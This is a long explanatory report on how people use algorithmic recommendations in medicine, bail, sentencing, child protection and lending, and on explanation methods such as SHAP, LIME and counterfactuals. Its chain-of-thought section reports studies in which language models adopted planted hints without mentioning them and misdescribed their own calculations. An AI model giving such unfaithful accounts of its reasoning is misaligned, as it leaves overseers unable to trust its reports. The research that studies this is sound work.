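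Which of these stages occur depends on the overlap. A weak algorithm harms the doctor's decisions only when the overlap is above one half. Below one half, complementarity begins at once and lasts until the algorithm does better without her. Complementarity never occurs when the overlap is above a higher limit, ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is three quarters in the example. She should then decide alone until the algorithm is better than she is, and leave the decision to it after that.

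Better algorithms do not necessarily reduce the overlap. If an algorithm draws more facts at random from the same records, the share of them that the doctor already knows stays about the same. Amin and colleagues conclude that, if people go on double-counting, a sufficiently good algorithm will always do better alone. This agrees with the meta-analyses, in which combinations lost most where the AI was better than people, and with the projection that a newer model would do better without the fact-checkers' final say. The conclusion assumes that the algorithm can get enough evidence. If most of what matters can only be learned by examining the patient, the algorithm may run out of facts before it is good enough to do better without the doctor.

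Real doctors also make other mistakes. The radiologists in the earlier experiment gave the AI too little weight, which would reduce the harm from a weak algorithm but lose more of the benefit from a strong one. The thresholds therefore show which factors matter, but a hospital could not use the figures themselves, particularly because Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real work to future research.

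Training and design can change the point at which the algorithm should take over. A hospital could train its doctors to ask which information the program already uses, or buy a display that separates new findings from those in the patient's notes. Developers could also train a program to predict what doctors tend to miss instead of predicting the diagnosis from scratch. Such a program might score lower on a standard test than one that duplicates what doctors know, but improve doctors' decisions more.

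## What changes when the decision is part of someone's job?

Most participants in the experiments described so far spent about an hour on an unfamiliar task, and nobody blamed them for a mistake. Judges, caseworkers and doctors have careers to protect. They make the same kind of decision thousands of times, often within minutes, and may have to answer for it later. Depending on the workplace, these pressures can make people follow a recommendation they doubt or reject one they believe. Staff in Polish job centres overrode fewer than 1% of an algorithm's classifications, while judges in one American city overrode more than half of its recommendations to detain someone.

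### How experts recognise a situation

Naturalistic decision-making is the study of how people make decisions at work, often under time pressure. Its best-known theory comes from Gary Klein, an American psychologist who interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s. In about 80% of 156 decisions, the commanders had gone straight to a single course of action, though Klein had expected them to compare a few options. In his *recognition-primed* model, an expert recognises a situation as a familiar type, so she knows what to look out for, what should happen next and what usually works. If she has time, she imagines carrying out the usual action, and changes or drops it if she foresees a problem. She then does the first thing that seems workable. This is a form of Simon's satisficing, but the expert's experience makes her first option a good one.

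One commander led his crew into a house with what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire did not respond to water, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been, so he ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. He had not worked out that the main fire was in the basement, but he had noticed that the situation did not fit the type of fire he had taken it for.

Under Klein's model, advice would work differently before and after the expert recognizes the situation. If a recommendation arrives before, it is one of the cues she uses to recognize what type of situation she is in, and she may then look for details that fit it. If it arrives after, she already has a plan and isn't comparing options. Naming a different action is then unlikely to change her mind, but pointing out something she didn't expect might, as the heat and the quiet did for the commander. The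 veterinary radiologists rarely changed a diagnosis they had already recorded, which fits this prediction, but they were not under time pressure and nobody designed that experiment to test Klein's model. The model also relies heavily on people's memories of how they reached a decision, which may be unreliable.

Klein and Daniel Kahneman had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in a 2009 paper they agreed that it deserves trust only when the environment contains reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A fire commander soon finds out whether he was right, but a judge who keeps a harmless person in jail never does, so decades on the bench may teach her little about which defendants she could have released.

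### Recommendations as defaults

A judge may also follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong because she would be in more trouble for a bad outcome if she had ignored it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it, so it affects what people want to do as well as what they believe.

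Suppose a judge thinks it is four times as bad to release someone who goes on to offend as to jail someone who would not have offended. She should detain a defendant when the probability of an offence is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and releasing a defendant who then offends would also expose her to bad publicity or an official inquiry, which she considers five times as bad as jailing someone who would not have offended. Her threshold falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. If she puts the probability at 15% after taking account of the recommendation, she will detain a defendant she would otherwise have released.

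McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons for this extra penalty. One is institutional, such as audits or a public backlash. The other is psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may treat the recommended action as the point from which they measure a loss. In both cases people follow the algorithm too often and leave some of their private information unused. More accurate probabilities would not remove the problem. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should make the recommendation that carries the larger penalty for overriding less often, and withhold its advice in borderline cases. This loses some of the algorithm's information, but it frees the judge to use her own.

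*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tests a related idea in an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. People who had its help did better than people alone or any of the algorithms alone. However, the participants had no jobs at stake, so the experiment does not show whether withholding advice reduces the fear of blame.

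Testing the theory of defaults in a real workplace requires a recommendation that changes while the information behind it stays the same. This happened in Kentucky in June 2011. Judges there could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A new policy then recommended against requiring money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how the algorithm calculated risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares these defendants with high-risk ones, who received no new recommendation. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50%.

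Part of this rise occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other cases, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, even though judges could learn nothing new from the rating.

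Albright argues that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed it. In the example above, if sharing the blame made a wrongful release half as bad for the judge (2 instead of 4), the judge's threshold would rise from 20% to 33%. The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure fear of blame. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted them to do.

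Evidence from elections also suggests that blame matters. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. The number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again changed little, so public scrutiny made judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving how they used it.

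### Overriding to look skilled

Fear for one's reputation can have the opposite effect. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who know how skilled they are and want their employer to think highly of them. Skilled workers predict better than the algorithm, and unskilled workers predict worse. The employer sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's prediction and the outcome.

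Suppose unskilled workers are right 60% of the time, the algorithm 70% and skilled workers 90%, with independent errors. When an unskilled worker disagrees with the algorithm on a yes-or-no question, she is right only about 39% of the time, so her employer would want her to follow it. But if all unskilled workers did this, only skilled workers would ever override the algorithm. Overriding it would then show that a worker was skilled, even if she turned out to be wrong, so every unskilled worker would want to override it too. In the model, unskilled workers override it some of the time. If half the workers are skilled, the workforce's overall accuracy is then below the 80% it would reach if only the unskilled workers followed the algorithm, but above the 75% it would reach if everyone ignored it.

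In this model, unskilled workers override an algorithm more often when it is less certain, partly because they lose less accuracy by doing so. Skilled workers also disagree with it more often in these cases, so an override looks more like a sign of skill. Weitzner points to evidence that radiologists with AI help do worse when the AI is uncertain, but this could have other explanations, such as the difficulty of the scans. Weitzner also cites a study that offers more direct support, in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations.

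The two theories make opposite predictions because they assume different things damage a career. Doctors have a reason to comply if their hospital investigates every failed override, while employees have a reason to disagree, at least occasionally, if their firm promotes people for independent judgement. Both papers are theoretical, and real workers may feel both pressures at once.

### Judges with other aims

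Professionals also override recommendations because they have goals the algorithm doesn't account for. In 2002 Virginia began giving judges a risk assessment for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft and fraud offences. It recommended that those with the lowest scores receive an alternative to jail or prison or, in some cases, a shorter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who were otherwise very similar. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

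So the recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it for fewer than half of the people who received it. Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Total imprisonment of eligible defendants stayed about the same, they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the tool's influence seemed to decline over time. Repeated use evidently doesn't affect everyone the same way, since the radiologists described at the start of the report rejected their program's positive findings less often in its second year than in its first.

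Age explains part of the disappointing result. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they had high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. After the tool was introduced, young defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Researchers running a laboratory experiment would have counted the judges' departures as errors of underreliance, but the judges may have predicted the risk correctly and still thought a 19-year-old deserved another chance. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude from simulations that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened young people's sentences.

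Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet sentences became shorter on average after its introduction. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they faced worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who would not have. A low score may have protected judges from criticism for leniency, as in Albright's account of Kentucky.

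### The outcomes nobody sees

To find out whether judges are right to override an algorithm, a researcher needs to know what would have happened if they had followed it. Court records show whether a defendant released against the algorithm's advice came back for trial, but if the judge detains him, nobody can know whether he would have. This is called the selective labels problem. It also affects research on hiring and lending, because a rejected applicant never gets to do the job or repay the loan.

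In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on how one assumes the detained defendants would have behaved if released. To narrow this range, the researchers relied on the court's shift system, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone in a given risk group, so their cases showed roughly how the whole group would have behaved. The researchers then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look worse.

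By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar years of experience, but seemed to make better use of information that it lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

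The estimates depend on predicting how people would behave if everyone in their risk group were released, though several prediction methods gave similar results. Randomly deciding which cases come with a recommendation avoids much of this difficulty. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its researchers believe is the first randomised trial of risk scores with real judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial. In about half of these cases, the judge received the algorithm's recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without it.

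Randomisation makes the two groups comparable, though it can't show what each detained person would have done if released. Suppose that, out of every 100 people, 12 are released without bail and then offend when the judge sees no recommendation, and 10 do when she sees one. Both groups should contain the same number of people who would offend if released without bail, so the judge must have required bail from two more of them when she saw the recommendation. If she required bail from five more people in total, the other three didn't need it, so she avoided two errors but made three new ones.

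In Dane County, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. She agreed with the algorithm in about 70% of cases without its recommendations and 75.5% with them, so her override rate alone would be a misleading measure of their influence. Because the same judge decided both sets of cases, she may have applied something she learned from the scores to cases without them, which would hide part of the recommendations' effect.

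| | Judge harsher than a lenient recommendation | Judge more lenient than a harsh recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city, recommendation shown | 12% | 54% |
| Dane County, recommendation shown | 11% | 48% |
| Dane County, recommendation not shown | 15% | 57% |

The Dane County judge disagreed with the algorithm only slightly more often when she had not seen its recommendation, so most of her agreement and disagreement would have occurred without it. The first two rows are therefore weaker evidence of frequent resistance to the algorithm than they appear.

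Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail from people who did not need it. This seems to contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm to rank defendants by risk and set its release rate to match each judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm's actual recommendations, which used a harsher cut-off than the judge's. An algorithm can rank people well and still make bad recommendations if someone sets the cut-off in the wrong place.

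### Courts and the laboratory

*Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), concludes that risk assessments have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Laboratory experiments had also suggested a limited effect. In one, participants changed their predictions of reoffending in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm. The Kentucky results suggest that the effect can be considerably larger when a recommendation comes with an official policy.

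Overreliance differs more clearly between courts and laboratories. Many participants in the experiments accepted wrong answers they could have caught, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges treat algorithms as a shortcut. Judges have more training and stronger views about their task, and a defendant's file contains much that the score leaves out. Laboratory studies of reoffending usually give participants a short, organized list of relevant facts. Participants probably predict better with this list than they would with a full file of police reports and victim statements, so these studies may overstate how well people do compared with the algorithm.

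Judges who often disagree with recommendations may still rely on them too much, because they could reject many good recommendations and still follow some bad ones. Researchers also know less about judges' goals than about those of laboratory participants, whom they can pay for accuracy alone. A judge's sentencing decision may reflect views on punishment and deterrence as well as the risk. Bail decisions are easier to study because the law in many places has judges consider little besides the risk that a defendant will miss court or offend.

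### Child protection and job centres

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a risk score since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff showed better discrimination, in the sense used earlier, than many laboratory participants did. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, so they had independent evidence to check the score against.

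Discretion can also reduce racial disparities or add to them. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, and that the staff's decisions reduced it to 9 points. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

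Poland's job centres are the clearest case of staff hardly ever overriding an algorithm. From 2014, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third were eligible for very little. Staff could change a profile, but according to official figures they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of having to justify a change to a supervisor. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

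The Polish figure fits the theory of costly defaults, but it does not show how many profiles staff thought were wrong. Staff recorded the answers themselves, so someone who disliked a likely result could have entered a different answer without it counting as an override. There was also no later outcome, like a missed court date, that could show which profile a person should have had.

### Working without the algorithm again

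People who regularly use an algorithm at work may become worse at doing the job without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The centres introduced a program that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but switched it off on some days as part of a trial. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the program was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done after its introduction with the program switched off.

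These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so it would be surprising if they had lost much of their skill in about three months. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had got used to waiting for the marker. Participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments were also still influenced by an AI when they later worked without it. But nobody randomised when the doctors started using the program, and other things changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, for instance, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal differences could have contributed.

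A newer trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar program. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the program | After its removal |
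|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped only the inexperienced doctors. They seem to have kept some of the gain, but that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about what individual trainees learned. In a small Polish study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, doctors who trained with such a program did better in their later examinations than those who trained without it.

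The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right, because the studies counted different things. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size and found no change in the number of advanced ones, which tend to be larger. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing very small growths, the Norwegian trial could not have detected the same problem, since it ignored polyps under 5 millimetres. The Norwegian doctors also worked without the program for months, while the Polish doctors switched between days with it and days without it, and may never have got used to searching alone again.

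## What counts as an explanation of a recommendation?

The program in the colonoscopy trials marks a growth on the screen and gives no reason. Other systems add what their developers call an explanation, such as a heat map, a list of the factors that counted most or a paragraph of text. But someone who asks "Why this recommendation?" may be asking about the system, the case or the proposed action, and a good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another.

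### Three questions about one loan

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan. The bank's program gives her 2 points for every £1,000 of income and subtracts 3 for every £1,000 of debt and 10 for every recently missed payment. It recommends lending to anyone with at least 20 points. She earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has missed one payment, so she has 60 − 36 − 10 = 14 points. The program recommends refusing the loan, and the loan officer follows the recommendation.

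If she asks why the program produced that output, the answer is that 14 is less than 20. That answer would be equally correct if the points had nothing to do with repaying loans.

A loan applicant may want to know why the bank thinks she might not repay. Answering that takes evidence about borrowers, which comes from outside the scoring program. Suppose 15% of past borrowers with scores like hers defaulted. The bank then expects that she will probably repay, and the explanation has to show why her risk is 15% rather than 5%. Perhaps people with her level of debt have too little money left over to get through a bad month.

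She may also ask why refusing is the right thing to do. If the bank would gain £1,000 when she repays and lose £9,000 when she defaults, it can expect to lose £500 by lending to her (0.85 × £1,000 − 0.15 × £9,000). So refusing is in its interest, but that does not settle whether it is fair to judge her by other people's defaults. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls the moral reasons for treating someone in a certain way a normative explanation. It has to be true, which means that the bank cannot justify the refusal by her debt if something else produced it. A justification therefore depends partly on how the program works. (What the bank owes her by law is a separate matter.)

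### What philosophers have required

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that we explain a fact by deriving it from general laws and particular circumstances. A bank's refusal of a loan follows in the same way from its scoring rule and the applicant's figures, although the rule is not a law of nature. On this account, to explain the refusal, a loan system must disclose its whole rule and all the information it had about the applicant.

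This requirement is both too weak and too strong. A neural network's output follows from its inputs and connection strengths, but there may be billions of connections, and reading through the calculation wouldn't help anyone understand the refusal any better. Some derivations also leave out the cause. We can work out a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

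Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a why-question always has a contrast, which people often leave unstated. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may mean why Adam and not Eve, or why the apple and not a pear. Peter Lipton added in 1990 that a good answer cites a causal difference between what happened and the alternative. Suppose the bank lent to the applicant's brother, who has the same income and debt but has never missed a payment. Her missed payment explains why it refused her and not him. If the bank also lent to a colleague with the same income and one missed payment but only £6,000 of debt, her larger debt explains why it refused her and not the colleague. To give her a good answer, a loan system would have to find out which comparison she has in mind.

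James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) argues that an explanation must show how the outcome would change if somebody intervened on one factor and left the rest alone. By this standard, a loan system would have to show how its recommendation would have changed if the applicant's income or debt had been different. But an applicant can change the income on the form without changing what she earns. If she types £33,000 instead of £30,000, the program recommends lending, but she is no more likely to repay. Finding out whether a real pay rise would lower her risk of default requires evidence about borrowers, which experiments on the program cannot supply.

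### The loan in three forms

Developers can explain an output in three main ways. They can use a *model simple enough to read*, such as the points score itself. They can use *feature attribution*, which divides the output among the inputs. Or they can give a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change in the inputs that would have reversed the output.

The table shows the score as she could read it, along with an attribution. SHAP, a popular attribution method based on game theory, starts from an average case and divides the difference between that case's score and this one's among the factors. For a score that just adds up points, each factor's share is its points in this case minus its average points.

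| | Applicant | Her points | Average applicant | Average points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | 60 | £35,000 | 70 | −10 |
| Debt | £12,000 | −36 | £8,000 | −24 | −12 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −10 | 0.5 | −5 | −5 |
| Total | | 14 | | 41 | −27 |

Attribution has a contrast built in, namely the average applicant, and a different comparison would give different numbers.

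Counterfactual explanations come closest to what Woodward requires. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them for automated decisions, with the example of a person who would have got a loan by earning £45,000 instead of £30,000. The paper looks for the smallest change that would have been enough, but notes that giving several different changes may be more helpful. Our applicant needs six more points, which she would have got with an income of £33,000, a debt of £10,000 or no missed payment. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how one weighs a pound of income against a pound of debt, and she cannot undo a missed payment.

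The missed payment has the smallest attribution in the table, yet without it she would have scored 24 and got the loan. A list of the "most important factors" can therefore mislead someone who wants to know what would have changed the result.

### Rudin's objection

With the points score, anyone can check these explanations against the rule. Most of the dispute is about black boxes, which are models too complicated to read or kept secret by their owners. To explain a black box, developers build a second, simpler model. A well-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum then serve as a *post hoc* explanation, one produced after the fact by a separate method.

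Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations that approximate a black box with a simpler model "must be wrong". If the simple model matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a person reading one can't tell whether it is wrong.

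Suppose the bank's program is a neural network that behaves like the points score, except that it gives no credit for income above £32,000. LIME tries incomes close to hers and correctly finds that each extra £1,000 is worth 2 points. She concludes that £33,000 would have been enough. But £33,000 would have given her 64 − 36 − 10 = 18 points, and no income, however high, would have got her the loan. A counterfactual method that tested £33,000 on the network itself would have shown that it was not enough.

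Rudin's deeper objection is that a simple model can match another model's outputs while using different factors. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a secret program that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. That would not make COMPAS fair. As with the flagpole, the mistake is to assume that a factor produced an output because we can derive the output from it.

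Explanations can also omit too much. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Heat maps show which part of an image mattered, but not how the program used it.

Rudin would use readable models instead, and argues that they are often just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income or age. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models predicted equally well, and one won a prize. On data from Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Decision-makers can also see what a readable model leaves out. A judge using COMPAS, by contrast, might not know that it ignores the seriousness of the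 current crime.

The case for interpretable models is weaker for scans and free text. Rudin describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples and is about as accurate as ordinary networks, but she acknowledges that such models are hard to build.

### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher agrees that a readable model is better when it is equally accurate, and that post hoc explanations work differently from the black box and sometimes disagree with it. But Fleisher argues that these explanations can still give understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models they know are false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not affect one another, yet it helps students understand why a heated gas expands. Even the false assumption helps them see that these interactions make almost no difference in ordinary conditions.

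In Fleisher's view, LIME can work in the same way. It replaces an unmanageable calculation with a simple one, sets unimportant factors to zero and concentrates on small changes, which people are more likely to be able to make. In one well-known case, it showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. The explanation misdescribed the program's calculations, but it let developers see what was wrong.

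Fleisher distinguishes understanding from both the explanation and the feeling of having understood. The applicant understands why the bank refused her if she accepts an explanation and can use it, for example to work out whether paying off £2,000 would have helped. Fleisher allows that there may be other ways to understand. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) also ties understanding to what a person can do. By this standard, the LIME explanation gives the applicant some understanding of the network, since she would be right about her debt but wrong about her income.

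Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, accepts the comparison with idealised models but doubts that current explanation methods idealise successfully. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that some idealisations fail. For example, a Dutch pollution model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Sullivan judges explanation methods by an influential view of idealisation on which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. (Fleisher's view is broader, and also lets a model leave out real causes so that others stand out.) One test is to remove every factor an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the output changes. An explanation of the loan refusal in our example that listed only debt and income would fail this test, because the bank would have lent to the applicant without the missed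 payment. Sullivan knows of no experiment that has applied this test to LIME or SHAP, but researchers have deliberately built models whose most important factor both methods miss.

Fleisher acknowledges such problems and claims only that post hoc explanations are not hopeless in principle. This seems right, but the comparison with physics leaves out what the audience knows. Physicists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressure. Unless somebody tells the loan applicant that her explanation breaks down at £32,000, she will not realise that it is only an approximation.

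### The link between the model and the world

Even a perfect account of the program would not explain to her why people similar to her default. In an earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main limit on our understanding of the world through a model is *link uncertainty* rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about.

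Sullivan compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need a biopsy. The second predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because it relied partly on which tests doctors ordered, and nearly everyone is tested for diabetes at routine check-ups. Researchers can draw hypotheses from it, but it does not yet explain why people fall ill. The third predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network was also picking up grooming and photographic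 conventions, so we can learn little from its accuracy about the origins of sexual orientation.

The points score is the reverse case, since it is completely readable but gives no evidence that a missed payment makes default more likely. With Rudin's remedy, we can therefore see how the program works, but we still need separate evidence about borrowers.

Critics reply that Sullivan's argument works only for a weak kind of understanding, and that we cannot use a network to explain why a mole is dangerous if we don't know which features the network uses. The skin cancer case partly supports them, because much of the understanding there comes from what doctors already knew. Sullivan has since qualified the view in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, arguing that when mistakes would do more harm, a model needs both stronger outside evidence and more transparency.

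### The reasons that language models write

A loan officer who consults a language model gets reasons in ordinary prose, and many models also write out a *chain of thought*, a series of steps leading to the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a chain of thought often isn't a direct record of how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like one. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the output. Following Fleisher, they require a faithful explanation to include the important causes, but not every internal calculation.

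In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues added a suggested answer to the questions they gave language models. The models usually adopted the suggestion and then wrote a justification that left it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another team looked inside a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a more exact calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

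These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with planted suggestions can exaggerate the problem. Written reasoning also seems to be more faithful on hard tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but also that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Comparing three figures with a cut-off is easy, so a model could well have settled on its answer about our applicant long before it finishes writing its paragraph.

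Researchers can test a model's stated reasons much as Woodward would. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors cited as decisive and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly. If a model recommends refusing the loan because of the applicant's low income, the officer can resubmit the application with an income of £45,000. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) includes a test that alters the written reasoning instead of the facts. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that reasoning.

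Neither test is conclusive, because an outcome can have more than one sufficient cause. If her debt alone would have led to a refusal, raising her income would not change the decision, even if her income also counted against her. Barez and colleagues report that language models often have several internal routes to the same answer, so deleting a step may not change the answer even if the step contributed to it.

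An explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check that justification against the patient and may learn why the diagnosis is correct. But she can't use it to predict what the model will do with the next patient, whose symptoms may resemble those of cases with a different diagnosis. Of the 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 that they surveyed, 217 relied on the written reasoning as an account of how the model worked, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

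## Do explanations help people know when to follow a recommendation?

An explanation could help a doctor decide whether to believe a program's diagnosis. Fok and Weld give the example of a program that reports lung cancer but highlights an area outside the lung, which should make any doctor suspicious. In most experiments, explanations have not regularly exposed bad recommendations in this way, although many researchers hoped they would. They have often made people accept more recommendations, including wrong ones, and have helped mainly when people could use them to check the answer quickly.

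### A formula people can read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In the first of its four experiments, 998 Americans estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help, and another 252 did so without a model. Everyone with the model saw the same predictions. Some also saw the formula, which, for example, added $350,000 for each bathroom. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment.

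People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added over a million dollars for the bathrooms alone and gave far too high a price. People who could see this calculation stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. The researchers got the same results when they repeated the experiment with 750 people and ordinary American prices.

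The researchers suspected that people had overlooked the odd layout because they were focused on the formula. In a later experiment they added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model better in an experiment where everyone made their own estimates first. The formula contained what people needed to spot the mistake, but it also drew their attention away from the apartment.

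### Reasons for an answer

Other researchers had reported that explanations improved decisions. In nearly all those studies, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% of the time on the law-school questions. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law-school questions.

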